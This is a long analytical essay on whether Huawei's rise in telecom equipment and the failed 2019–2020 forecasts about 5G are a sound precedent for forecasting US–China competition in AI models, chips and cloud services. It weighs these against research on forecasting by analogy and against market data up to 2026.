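# Huawei and 5G as a precedent for forecasting AI competition

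## The 5G episode and the argument drawn from it

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes equipment for mobile phone networks. Between the late 1980s and the late 2010s it grew from a reseller of other firms' telephone gear into the world's largest supplier, while the North American companies that had led the industry shrank, merged or closed. From 2018 the United States and several allies tried to keep Huawei out of fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and to cut off its supply of advanced chips. American executives and officials now cite this history to warn that China could spread its artificial intelligence around the world the way Huawei spread its base stations.

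### Mobile networks and the companies behind them

About once a decade, companies agree on specifications for how a new generation of phones and mobile networks will exchange data, and the industry upgrades its equipment to match. They agreed on the 3G, 4G and 5G specifications through an international body called 3GPP. Anyone who follows the specifications has to use certain patented inventions, and the owners of these standard-essential patents can charge a licence fee.

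Vendors such as Huawei, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland make network equipment, and operators such as Vodafone buy it and run the phone networks. The three vendors compete mainly in the market for the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas, radios and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. Operators built 5G largely on top of their 4G equipment, so an operator that already owned Huawei 4G equipment had to either stay with Huawei or pay to replace that equipment.

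### How Huawei grew

For most of the twentieth century, the leading maker of telecom equipment was American. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021) traces the decline of the American industry to the break-up of AT&T, the telephone monopoly. AT&T's manufacturing arm became Lucent in the mid-1990s, and by 1999 Lucent was the largest telecom equipment company in the world, with Nortel of Canada second. Then sales collapsed. Lucent cut its research spending from an average of $5 billion a year in 1998–2000 to $1.2 billion a year in 2004–2006 and merged with the French company Alcatel. Nokia later bought the merged company. Nortel, whose accounts were in disorder, had failed by the end of the 2000s.

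Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company took apart Chinese and foreign equipment to learn how it worked, and sold its own switches in rural China. It won its first contract outside the mainland in Hong Kong in 1996, and was selling in Russia and Kenya within two years. By the mid-2000s it had about a tenth of the world market for mobile infrastructure.

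The Chinese state supported Huawei throughout its rise, at first with direct subsidies and later with a protected home market and cheap credit for the company's customers. Rubin and colleagues cite a count of 99 state-backed loans worth about $14.8 billion, 57 of them to African buyers. Huawei's prices were typically at least 30 per cent below its competitors'. The company also spent heavily on research and faced repeated accusations of theft. In 2003 it admitted that an employee had copied part of the software in Cisco's routers. Rubin and colleagues attribute the speed of Huawei's rise mostly to state support, but also to its research and its willingness to serve poor markets.

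The first commercial 5G networks opened in 2019, after the US campaign against Huawei had begun. Australia had barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Britain followed in 2020. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence, and it later extended the rule to chips that foreign companies make with American equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, and later another $3 billion, to pay rural American operators to remove Chinese equipment, and the work was still unfinished in September 2026, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Sharma reports that Huawei was still the world's largest telecom equipment vendor at that date and led in declared 5G standard-essential patents. American officials had feared that Huawei's equipment could be used for spying or shut off in a crisis. Sharma notes that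 nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state spying through a Huawei back door.

### Models, weights and the AI stack

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Training and running models takes processing power, or compute, from specialised chips in data centres.

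OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models for free and run them on their own machines, but they have to pay for the chips and electricity.

The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on: chips, data centres and cloud, models, and applications. Buyers can combine layers from different suppliers. A ministry can, for example, run a Chinese model on American chips in a data centre owned by a local company. Mixing suppliers is harder with a base station, where one vendor has usually supplied the hardware and software together.

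### Who makes the comparison

On 8 May 2025, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly would win the AI race. He said the lesson of Huawei and 5G was that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant" (*Senate Hearing 119-143*).

In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) recalls that Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the products that defined international standards, and that Huawei then overtook them through its own innovation and subsidised sales, above all in developing countries. He expects AI to have network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and so expects the "fastest first mover" to win. In this account Huawei entered the market late, which makes it an odd example of first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit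 of entering a market before rivals, unless "first" means first to sell widely in a given country.

Microsoft had a large financial stake in the answer. It was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure and building in more than forty countries. In his testimony, Smith asked the government to drop the numerical caps in the AI Diffusion Rule but keep its security conditions on where the chips went. The rule, a Biden administration regulation, limited how many advanced chips countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates could buy. The Trump administration rescinded the rule the same month.

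Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a different worry about Huawei. In her opening statement, recorded in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), she warned that moving slowly would lead to "another Huawei", with the United States behind and asking other countries to tear out systems they had already installed. She proposed a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would tell other countries whom to buy from. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, replied that countries outside the group would still want AI and would go ahead with whatever they could get.

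In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar argument about Huawei's chips rather than its 5G equipment. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reported an interview in which he said that if the United States restricted its sales to the world too tightly, it would one day find that "Huawei is everywhere" in a market it once had to itself. At an Amazon Web Services conference on 10 June, MeriTalk reported, Sacks said that the United States would have won the AI competition if American technology made up 80 per cent of global compute five years later.

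Sacks was speaking as an official whom the president had ordered to win the race. He was also a partner in the investment firm Craft Ventures, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China* (2025). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, xAI and Amazon, which hosted that conference.

*America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) presents the most pessimistic version of the comparison. It argues that operators across much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East adopted Chinese equipment because it was "good enough, cheap enough", and that American warnings came after they had installed it. The authors see the same appeal in free Chinese AI models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, though they acknowledge that AI has more varied inputs than 5G, that consumers drive more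 of the demand, and that the competition is easier to see. They recommend that the United States and its partners offer affordable open models and put less pressure on other governments to pick a side. Krejsa worked on cyber strategy in the Biden White House, Costello was a Commerce Department official under Trump, and Benich came from In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Judging by their biographies, none of them sells AI, but all three come from the national security community whose 5G diplomacy they criticise.

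Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University who once worked at a telecommunications law firm, thinks the comparison fails for model weights, because a government that has downloaded a model can copy it and keep it forever, and nobody can embargo the file or remove it as they could a radio. But Sharma thinks the resemblance is so close for the infrastructure around the weights that it is "barely an analogy at all". Chinese state finance, training programmes and bundles of equipment are going to the same countries as before, often from the same companies. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. Alibaba gives Qwen away and earns money from the cloud service that customers then rent.

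On this view, a country comes to depend on the next release of one family of models, and on the engineers and tools it has built up around that family. Sharma concedes that this dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can move to an American model within months. As long as that is true, the analogy holds better for what Chinese companies are trying to build than for whether customers will find it hard to leave.

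### What the argument claims

People who cite Huawei in this debate may be making any of several claims, and one can be true while another is false. For example, cheap products could win customers in poor countries without locking them in, and a leader could set the standards and still earn little.

The idea that early adoption is hard to reverse rests on switching costs, which are what a customer must spend or lose to replace one supplier with another. Economists call it lock-in when these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The table lists each claim, its support in the 5G episode, and a forecast that someone could have drawn from it by May 2025. "Third countries" are those other than the United States and China.

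| Claim | Support in the 5G episode | Forecast for AI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, adequate products win price-sensitive markets | Huawei undercut rivals by 30 per cent or more and took about half the 4G market, mostly in emerging economies, according to Rubin and colleagues | Chinese models and AI services lead in lower-income third countries |
| Early adoption is hard to reverse | American rural operators were still removing Chinese equipment in 2026 | Most customers who chose a supplier by May 2025 still use it |
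| The leader sets the standards and collects the rewards | Huawei leads in declared 5G standard-essential patents | The country with the best models also writes the technical rules and earns most of the money |
| Restrictions weaken the rival | Chip rules damaged Huawei's phone business | The gap between the best American and Chinese models widens |
| Restrictions strengthen the rival | Huawei remained the largest network vendor | Chinese chips displace American ones in third countries |

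Rubin and colleagues had already called 5G a "cautionary tale" for AI in 2021, and their version has the clearest mechanism. They argue that American companies stayed out of network equipment because margins were thin and the work took a decade to pay off. Vendors' margins were between 3 and 8 per cent in 2020, compared with 21 to 42 per cent for the big American internet and software firms. State backing let a company accept low, slow returns that its rivals could not.

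If low profits are why the United States lost its place in telecom equipment, AI looked like a poor match by May 2025. The software firms that had found network equipment too unprofitable to enter were investing heavily in AI, including $80 billion from Microsoft. The explanation might still apply to parts of AI with low returns, such as free models for languages with few speakers, but it gives no reason to expect American companies to abandon frontier AI.

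### One episode, opposite policies

Smith and Sacks used Huawei's rise to argue for selling more American chips abroad. In June 2025 Sacks still said that the leading American chips should stay out of China. By 15 July he was defending a decision to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less advanced AI chip. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that the reason was again to keep business from Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in such sales, had made much the same argument.

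Some legislators instead cite the episode to argue for tighter rules, because they see letting Huawei's equipment in as the mistake. Sharma reports that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese AI models and pointed to the multibillion-dollar programme for removing Huawei equipment. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to clear DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

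Those who want more exports point to the years when Huawei sold to countries that Western vendors served badly or charged too much, while those who want restrictions point to the cost of removing Huawei's equipment. Both accounts are accurate, and a government could act on both by selling chips to Kenya while keeping Chinese models out of its own ministries. The camps do disagree about what restrictions do to a rival. Huawei's record supports either answer, depending on whether one looks at its phone business after 2019 or its place in the network market in 2026. Anyone using "Remember Huawei" to forecast the results of chip controls therefore has to specify which effect will be larger, and by when.

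Many of the people who chose this example had something to sell or a policy to defend. This is also true of *The Huawei Moment*, which came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Transformer reports that several people behind the Biden administration's 2022 chip controls had worked there at the same time. These interests do not make the arguments false, but they help explain why each speaker stopped at the part of the story that suited them.

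### What research says about forecasting from analogies

Psychologists and forecasters have studied this habit less than one might expect. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports the view they already hold and then stop looking. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing Eastport with a single other port, Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

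To see whether people could do better, Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts and disguised those that had already happened. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a dispute between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, wrote down the similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes each case's outcome most resembled. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert believed.

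Experts' forecasts were accurate 32 per cent of the time without the procedure, over 106 forecasts, and 46 per cent of the time with it, over 97 forecasts. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same two accuracy figures for the experts.

Accuracy depended most on how many analogies an expert came up with. Forecasts from experts with a single analogy were right 38 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for those with two or more. Among the latter, experts who also had direct experience of their closest case were right 60 per cent of the time, though they made only 23 forecasts. Long experience in conflict management did not help. In the 22 instances where experts predicted something other than what their own analogies implied, they were right a quarter of the time, whereas the mechanical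 rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

Green and Armstrong say that eight situations are too few to settle the matter. They also did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall several similar disputes may know more about disputes in general. If so, asking a poorly informed person for a second analogy would do little good. A pay dispute that ends within months also differs greatly from a contest between two countries' industries. Still, a study of private-equity investment decisions, *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), found a result in the same direction. A whole reference class of comparable cases served better than a few that the decision maker happened to know well.

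Most of those who cite Huawei offer only that case, and they chose it knowing how it turned out. An analyst drawing a lesson from telecom equipment in 1999 would have looked at Lucent and Nortel, first and second in the world, and concluded that established leaders keep their lead. Other cases were available in 2025. Rubin and colleagues themselves describe how Japanese chipmakers began to outpace American ones in the 1980s, how the US government funded research and a joint industry programme, and how American chip designers had a secure lead by the end of the decade. How much the government's money contributed is disputed. At the hearing where Smith spoke, Senator Tim Sheehy recalled the space race, which the Soviet Union led at first but lost. The forecast is much less clear when these cases are considered alongside Huawei.

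### Turning the analogy into a forecast

Smith's statement to the Senate includes no date or measurable quantity, so almost any outcome could be made to fit it. It also leaves unclear who should worry. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If whoever gets there first is hard to supplant, that was good news for the United States, at least in the countries where those users lived. Smith drew a warning from the same rule because he was thinking of places where nobody had yet sold much AI.

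To test the analogy fairly, each of its claims has to be turned into a forecast with a date and a measure, based only on what people had said or could have known by May 2025. The forecasts can then be checked against the record to December 2026. The essays by Krejsa and colleagues and by Sharma came later, when part of that record was already visible, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that the precedent had predictive power. The earlier statements of the same claims, by Smith and by Rubin and colleagues, carry more weight.

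The analogy should also lead to better forecasts than someone who had never heard of Huawei would make. Green and Armstrong tested their procedure in a similar way, by comparing it with experts who worked without it. A forecaster could predict from the price alone that free models would find users in poor countries. The precedent is useful where it leads to a different prediction, such as that those users would be unable to switch when something better became available.

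Nineteen months is a short time in which to judge a forecast of lock-in. Huawei took about a decade to get from its first contract outside mainland China to a tenth of the world market, and the cost of removing its equipment came later still. A forecast of lock-in that has not come true by December 2026 may be wrong or early. Nineteen months is a much stricter test of claims about which models people choose, or how far Chinese developers trail American ones, because new models come out so often.

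## The 2019–2020 forecasts that 5G would repeat 4G

American officials based their forecasts for 5G on what had happened with 4G. The United States had built fast 4G networks early, and American companies had gone on to dominate smartphone software and online services. Officials concluded that whichever country led in 5G would gain similar advantages, and in 2019 that country appeared to be China. People later used 5G to forecast AI in the same way. Some of the officials' forecasts were for 2025, so they can now be compared with what happened.

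### What the forecasters expected, and why

Medin and Louie (2019) set out the argument in *The 5G Ecosystem*, a report for the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Medin worked for Google, and Louie was a venture capitalist who had been the first head of In-Q-Tel. In their account, AT&T and Verizon built LTE, the main form of 4G, across the United States in the early 2010s. LTE was about ten times as fast as 3G, so people bought new phones to use it. Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix built services that used the extra speed. When other countries installed LTE, the same phones and services spread there.

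Medin and Louie expected 5G to follow the same sequence as 4G, with China in the lead. China planned to open the first widespread 5G network in 2020, on radio frequencies that most other countries had also chosen. They expected Chinese internet companies to design services for fast networks at home and have them ready when other countries caught up. Chinese phones and internet services would then probably become dominant, even if the United States excluded them.

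Ten months later US Attorney General William Barr, a former general counsel of Verizon, made a bolder version of the case. In *Attorney General William Barr’s Keynote Address*, he told a Washington conference in February 2020 that the United States had captured most of the economic opportunity from 4G because it had developed the technology. He thought 5G would matter far more because it would connect and control the machines in factories, farms and transport systems.

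| Forecast | Reason given | Due | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading country gains hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue | Other countries' suppliers have to build to the leader's specifications | 2029 | Medin and Louie |
| Chinese phones and internet services probably become dominant | Companies with fast networks at home develop the new services first | No date | Medin and Louie |
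| The contest for dominance in 5G markets and applications is over | Research is expensive, so the largest seller can outspend its rivals | February 2025 | Barr |
| 5G in industry opens up $23 trillion of new opportunities | 5G becomes the control system for industrial machinery | 2025 | Barr |
| China produces better AI | Chinese 5G equipment captures data, and AI learns from data | No date | Barr |

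Similar claims were common in business. Deloitte's *5G* said that the first countries to adopt 5G could expect more than a decade of competitive advantage. Scepticism was also common. Fortune (2018) doubted that history fitted the theory, since the United States had led in 4G and Google and Uber still faced Chinese equals in Alibaba and Didi. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected 5G to add trillions of dollars to the world economy, but its *Securing Our 5G Future* (2019) called the idea of a race misleading and warned that operators did not yet know how they would profit from 5G.

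### What 5G has earned

Barr gave no source for the $23 trillion. Huawei (2018) had published the same number for the same year as its forecast for the size of the entire digital economy. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Barr used a figure from Huawei's marketing to warn about the company, and mistakenly attributed the value of the entire digital economy to industrial uses of 5G.

Other forecasts from the time were much lower, although they measured different things over different periods. *5G for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Mauro, 2019) listed an estimate of $12.3 trillion by 2035. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, expected 5G to contribute $2.2 trillion over fifteen years, according to TelecomTV's *New GSMA Study* (2019). PwC estimated in *The global economic impact of 5G* that 5G would add $1.3 trillion to world output by 2030.

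No one can observe 5G's contribution directly, but the contribution of all mobile technology provides a rough ceiling. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) estimates that this was $7.6 trillion in 2025, or 6.4 per cent of the world economy. Most of that is a modelled gain in productivity, and GSMA has a strong incentive to estimate high. Barr's figure for new industrial opportunities alone was three times that total.

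Operators' revenue is easier to measure. Most customers moved from a 4G contract to a 5G one, so the useful figure is total revenue. GSMA Intelligence's *The Mobile Economy 2020* (2020) put this at $1.03 trillion in 2019 and forecast growth of around 1 per cent a year to 2025. The 2025 total was $1.19 trillion, or growth of about 2.4 per cent a year if the later edition counted revenue in the same way. Operators did better than their trade body had forecast, but US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same six years, so their revenue fell in real terms. An analyst who ignored 4G's history and extended the recent trend would have come much closer than Barr.

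Equipment makers did worse. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia put the radio access network (RAN) market at about $35 billion in 2025, after a fall of around a fifth between 2022 and 2024. The research firm Dell'Oro calculates that the market did not grow between 2020 and 2025, when operators built most of their 5G networks, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Spending on 5G replaced spending on 4G. *Omdia sees RAN growth outside China despite weak global market* (Tomás, 2026) put sales at $17 billion for the first half of 2026. Growth then reached its fastest rate in five years, but *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat* (Blackman, 2026) reported that forecasters still expected little change in spending.

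These sums make the forecast of "hundreds of billions" look strange. At the 2025 rate, a company that sold every base station in the world would need ten years to take in $350 billion. Huawei was the largest vendor in 2025, but Ericsson was ahead of it outside China, so the contest Barr expected to be over was still going on. China could reach the forecast amount by 2029 if the total includes every 5G phone its companies sell. Medin and Louie did not say what to count, or how much China would have earned without leading in 5G.

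Barr valued the whole market for 5G infrastructure at $76 billion and said that China was offering more than $100 billion to finance customers' purchases. This financing was not necessarily a loss, because customers repay loans. But a seller that offers more credit than its market is worth must expect to gain somewhere else, and Barr thought China would gain in industry.

That reward has been slow to arrive. The best available measure is sales of equipment for private wireless networks, which factories, ports and mines install for their own use. Dell'Oro Group's *Private Wireless RAN Growth Slows to 16 Percent in 2025* (2026) reported that these sales grew by 16 per cent in 2025, well under half the previous year's rate. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson were the leading suppliers. The figure is global, however, and China's factories often use public networks instead. The Chinese government counts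 thousands of industrial 5G projects, but that count doesn't show how much they earn or whether cables and Wi-Fi would have been enough. Chinese operators have cut their spending on RAN now that they have built most of their 5G networks. Factories may be making heavy use of the existing capacity, but they have not created enough demand to prevent these cuts.

Barr's forecast about AI was no more accurate. Base stations carry mostly encrypted data, and owning the equipment does not give its maker a usable copy. In the following years, developers trained large language models mainly on text and code from the internet. At the end of 2026 American companies still had the most capable models, although China had by far the largest 5G network.

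### Phones, apps and TikTok

Chinese brands sell roughly half of the world's smartphones. They were already close to that share in 2019, before 5G could have helped them. Apple and Samsung were still the two largest makers in 2025, and Apple took the largest share of the industry's profits. Outside China, almost every smartphone runs Apple's or Google's operating system, so even people who buy Chinese phones there usually use an American app store.

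American sanctions explain part of this, because they crippled Huawei's phone business just as 5G phones went on sale. But Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo kept their access to American chips and Google's software. They had the same fast networks at home and sold plenty of phones abroad. Neither these companies nor the online services that came with their phones became dominant.

The timing of TikTok's rise does not fit Medin and Louie's mechanism, although its success appears to support their forecast. TikTok was the first Chinese app to win a mass audience across most of the world, and it announced a billion monthly users in September 2021, two years after the first 5G networks opened. But its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had started the domestic version, Douyin, in 2016 and taken TikTok abroad in 2017. In August 2018, when no operator was yet selling a 5G phone contract, ByteDance merged TikTok with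 Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app it had bought that was already popular with American teenagers.

Short videos also play well over 4G or Wi-Fi, and most of TikTok's early users had no 5G. GSMA expects only about a fifth of Africa's mobile connections to use 5G even in 2030. ByteDance got ahead with software that was unusually good at predicting what people wanted to watch next, and it spent heavily on advertising. If a network generation helped TikTok, it was 4G, whose rewards had supposedly gone to the United States.

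The shopping app Temu is a slightly harder case, because its Chinese owner launched it in the United States in 2022, when 5G was widespread. But Temu shows people photographs of cheap goods, which load easily on a 4G phone. Judged only on the outcome, Medin and Louie deserve partial credit for expecting Chinese apps to succeed abroad, but they deserve none for their reasoning, which is the part a forecaster would apply to AI.

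### Did early 4G make America's app companies?

The forecasts started from a doubtful account of 4G. Brookings' *The real 5G race is to serve all Americans* points out that the United States was not the first to market with any generation from 1G to 4G, or with LTE. The operator TeliaSonera opened LTE networks in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, a year before Verizon. Medin and Louie themselves put Finland ahead of the United States in building a comprehensive LTE network. Yet Finland's phone maker, Nokia, lost its customers to Apple and Samsung in those years and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

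The American companies' dates also fit poorly with the argument that America's 4G lead helped make them global powers. Amazon, Netflix, Google and Facebook were all in business before 4G existed. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 but sold no iPhone that could use LTE until September 2012. The Wall Street Journal article that Brookings disputes gave Instagram as an example of a service that might not have become a global power without America's 4G lead. Instagram launched on the iPhone in October 2010 and had about 30 million users by April 2012, before it released a version for any other phone.

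Faster networks surely helped these companies afterwards. Video played poorly over 3G on a moving bus, and American developers soon had tens of millions of domestic customers with fast phones. Medin and Louie argued that leading in 4G had benefited the United States, citing an estimate by the consultancy Recon Analytics that 4G contributed to 70 per cent growth in the American wireless industry between 2011 and 2014. Recon Analytics later worked on a study with CTIA, the industry's lobby group. CTIA's *4G Wireless Transformed America's Economy, New Study Shows* (2020) reports that 4G saves American consumers $130 billion a year. Both figures describe the benefits of having 4G. A country that installed it three years later would have had most of those benefits too, so neither figure shows what the United States gained by being early.

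American companies also had advantages that did not come from their wireless networks, including a large and rich home market, plentiful investors, and control of the two operating systems on which everyone else's apps had to run. No one can know how much each of these mattered compared with fast networks. But Apple's and Google's operating systems were both on sale by 2008, and it seems unlikely that another company would have taken their position if LTE had arrived a year or two later.

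Medin and Louie's history contains other cases that could have made them more cautious. Nokia and Ericsson did prosper when Europe led in 2G, but Japan led in 3G and, by their own account, American operating systems later displaced Japanese ones, even in Japan. They also report that the ten largest internet companies by revenue were all American in 2009 and that four of the ten were Chinese by 2019. China's internet companies therefore caught up during the decade when the United States led in 4G, even though Chinese operators did not start selling 4G until December 2013. A huge home market that kept out Google and Facebook seems to have mattered more to them than when 4G arrived.

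The forecasts were much more accurate about radio spectrum than about history. American operators planned to build 5G mainly on very high frequencies, called millimetre wave, because the military occupied much of the mid-band spectrum that other countries were using. Google calculated for the Board that millimetre-wave equipment on 72,735 existing towers and rooftops would bring speeds of 100 megabits per second to 11.6 per cent of Americans, while mid-band equipment on the same sites would bring them to 57.4 per cent. The Board's report warned that the United States was about to build a network unlike everyone else's, with few suppliers. Mid-band did become the main spectrum for 5G, and the US government auctioned a large block of it from December 2020, as Barr had urged.

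The forecasts about the quality of American networks plausibly failed only because Washington acted on the warnings. That does not explain why the forecast about phones and apps failed, since it depended on China building a large 5G network early, which China did.

The better defence of the argument from 4G is that 5G created few new businesses for any country to win. The argument requires both that the new technology create large new businesses and that the first country to install it win them. 4G made phones noticeably more useful, while most people with 5G do what they did before, a little faster. If there were few new businesses to win, 5G provides little evidence about who would have won them. On this reading, the forecasters' worst mistake was to assume that every generation would create as much new business as the last.

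### Who earns money from AI

By May 2025, AI had already generated the large revenues that 5G had failed to produce. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train models, had revenue of $130.5 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Its profit of $72.9 billion was twice the annual sales of the entire RAN market.

Most of Nvidia's revenue came from cloud and internet companies. GSMA reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their combined capital spending to more than $300 billion in 2025, largely for AI. That is more than eight times what the world's mobile operators spent on RAN equipment that year. GSMA expects those operators to invest $1.2 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The four American companies would spend that much in four years at their 2025 rate.

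In 2026 AI contributed more than 5G to the growth of telecom equipment makers. Their sales rose by 5 per cent in the first half of the year, and connections for AI data centres accounted for nearly all of the increase, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). In November Blackman reported a 24 per cent increase in revenue from optical transport, the equipment that sends data through fibre-optic cables.

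The suppliers' revenue comes from the cloud companies, and it is less clear whether those companies will earn back what they spend. They rent out computing power and use it in their own products, but much of what they are building is for demand they expect later. GSMA, whose members have struggled to earn back their own network spending, lists the possibility that AI spending will not lead to profitable services among the main risks to the world economy.

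Companies that mainly develop models were in the weakest position when Smith spoke to the Senate. OpenAI had expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Its sales and computing bills have both multiplied since. It also competes with developers that give their weights away. This limits what anyone can charge for a model that is no longer among the best, so a lead in models earns money only while customers will pay extra for a better one.

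Users' gains are the hardest to count because they seldom appear as revenue. GSMA found, for example, that customer care made up almost half of mobile operators' AI deployments in 2025, and that about 80 per cent of deployments were mainly meant to make the operator itself more efficient. If an operator answers complaints more cheaply and its rivals do the same, much of the saving may go to subscribers, whatever country they live in and whoever built the model.

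The forecast that the leading country will collect the rewards is therefore safer for AI than it was for 5G, at least for chips and cloud services. American companies were already collecting most of that revenue in May 2025, so the forecast did not depend on industries that might appear later. Some of the money still goes to other countries, because TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies much of their memory.

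The forecast is weaker when it extends from the best models to their uses. Expecting the country with the best model to also dominate robotics or drug development repeats Barr's inference from base stations to smart farms. Robot makers and drug companies can rent a foreign model or download a free one, much as ByteDance built TikTok for phones that ran American software.

RAN vendors' sales peaked while operators were building their networks, then fell by a fifth once the main work was done. AI chips go out of date faster than base stations, so buyers will have to replace them sooner. But if what customers pay for AI does not catch up with the cost of the data centres, chip makers' sales could fall in the same way, even if AI turns out to be far more useful than 5G.

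## Huawei's overtaking of Western vendors and the spread of Chinese AI models

Ericsson had been making telephone equipment for more than a century when Huawei sold its first switches. Huawei still overtook it, which is hard to reconcile with Brad Smith's first-mover lesson. The forecast that cheap, adequate Chinese products spread quickly fits the history much better. By the end of 2026, there was plenty of evidence on whether that forecast also held for AI models.

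### How a latecomer took the lead

In the 1990s Huawei formed joint ventures with provincial telecom authorities and shared the profits with their managers and staff, who helped decide whose equipment to buy. The government named Huawei a national champion in 1996. According to Rubin and colleagues, contracts with the state-owned operators China Telecom and China Mobile had made Huawei China's most profitable equipment maker by the end of 1999.

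Huawei struggled abroad at first because foreign vendors had more experience and could afford to compete with its low prices. It opened training centres in Angola, Egypt and Nigeria, and formed joint ventures with Western companies, including its future rivals Lucent and Nokia. It also put 4 billion yuan, then nearly $500 million, and 3,500 research staff into 3G. Vodafone and Telefónica became customers. Huawei had caught up by December 2009, when TeliaSonera opened the first LTE networks, one built by Ericsson in Stockholm and the other by Huawei in Oslo.

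As Chinese operators prepared for 4G, the government reportedly ordered them to reserve at least 70 per cent of their equipment purchases for Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival, ZTE. Rubin and colleagues estimate that China made up about 40 per cent of the world market for 4G equipment. If both figures are right, the quota set aside about 28 per cent of world demand for the two companies before either had sold a 4G base station abroad. Sweden and Finland were too small to offer Ericsson and Nokia anything comparable. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts China's later quota for 5G at more than 90 per cent.

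State banks also lent to Huawei's foreign customers. Yap (2019), in *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, found that two of these banks had made more than $30 billion in credit available to those customers over two decades. For at least Huawei's first ten years abroad, the banks charged customers in developing countries about 3 per cent interest, around half of China's benchmark rate for five-year loans.

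An operator that borrowed $100 million for five years and repaid the principal at the end would pay $15 million in interest at 3 per cent and $30 million at 6 per cent. The cheaper loan would save it about as much as a 15 per cent discount on the equipment, and Huawei's prices were already some 30 per cent below its rivals'. Many operators in poor countries would have had to pay a commercial bank more than 6 per cent, if they could get a loan at all.

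Large European operators could borrow elsewhere, and they also needed equipment that worked well. Huawei hired graduates of China's best universities at competitive salaries and made a point of spending at least a tenth of its sales on research, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competing Through Joint Innovation*. The company says it spent more than $600 million on 5G research between 2009 and 2013, and another $1.4 billion in 2017 and 2018. By then it had large sales at home and abroad to fund the research.

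### Subsidy and engineering

Yap estimated that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support. The table shows what went into the total.

| Kind of support | Estimate | Why people dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders | $46 billion | Borrowers repay loans, and customers left much of the credit unused |
| Tax savings, 2008–2018 | $25 billion | Other technology companies could claim many of the same tax breaks |
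| Cheap land for a research campus | $2 billion | The estimate relies on average prices for similar plots |
| Grants since 2008 | $1.6 billion | Huawei disclosed these itself but calls them small |

Huawei replied that it had "never received any additional or special treatment" (South China Morning Post, *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government 'no different'*). It also said that government research subsidies came to less than 0.3 per cent of its revenue (Converge Digest). Yap's figures are consistent with that, since the $1.6 billion in grants is 0.3 per cent of Huawei's reported revenue from 2008 to 2018, which was roughly $550 billion. Including the tax savings and the land raises the figure to about 5 per cent. The two sides disagree much less about the size of the grants than about what else to count as a subsidy.

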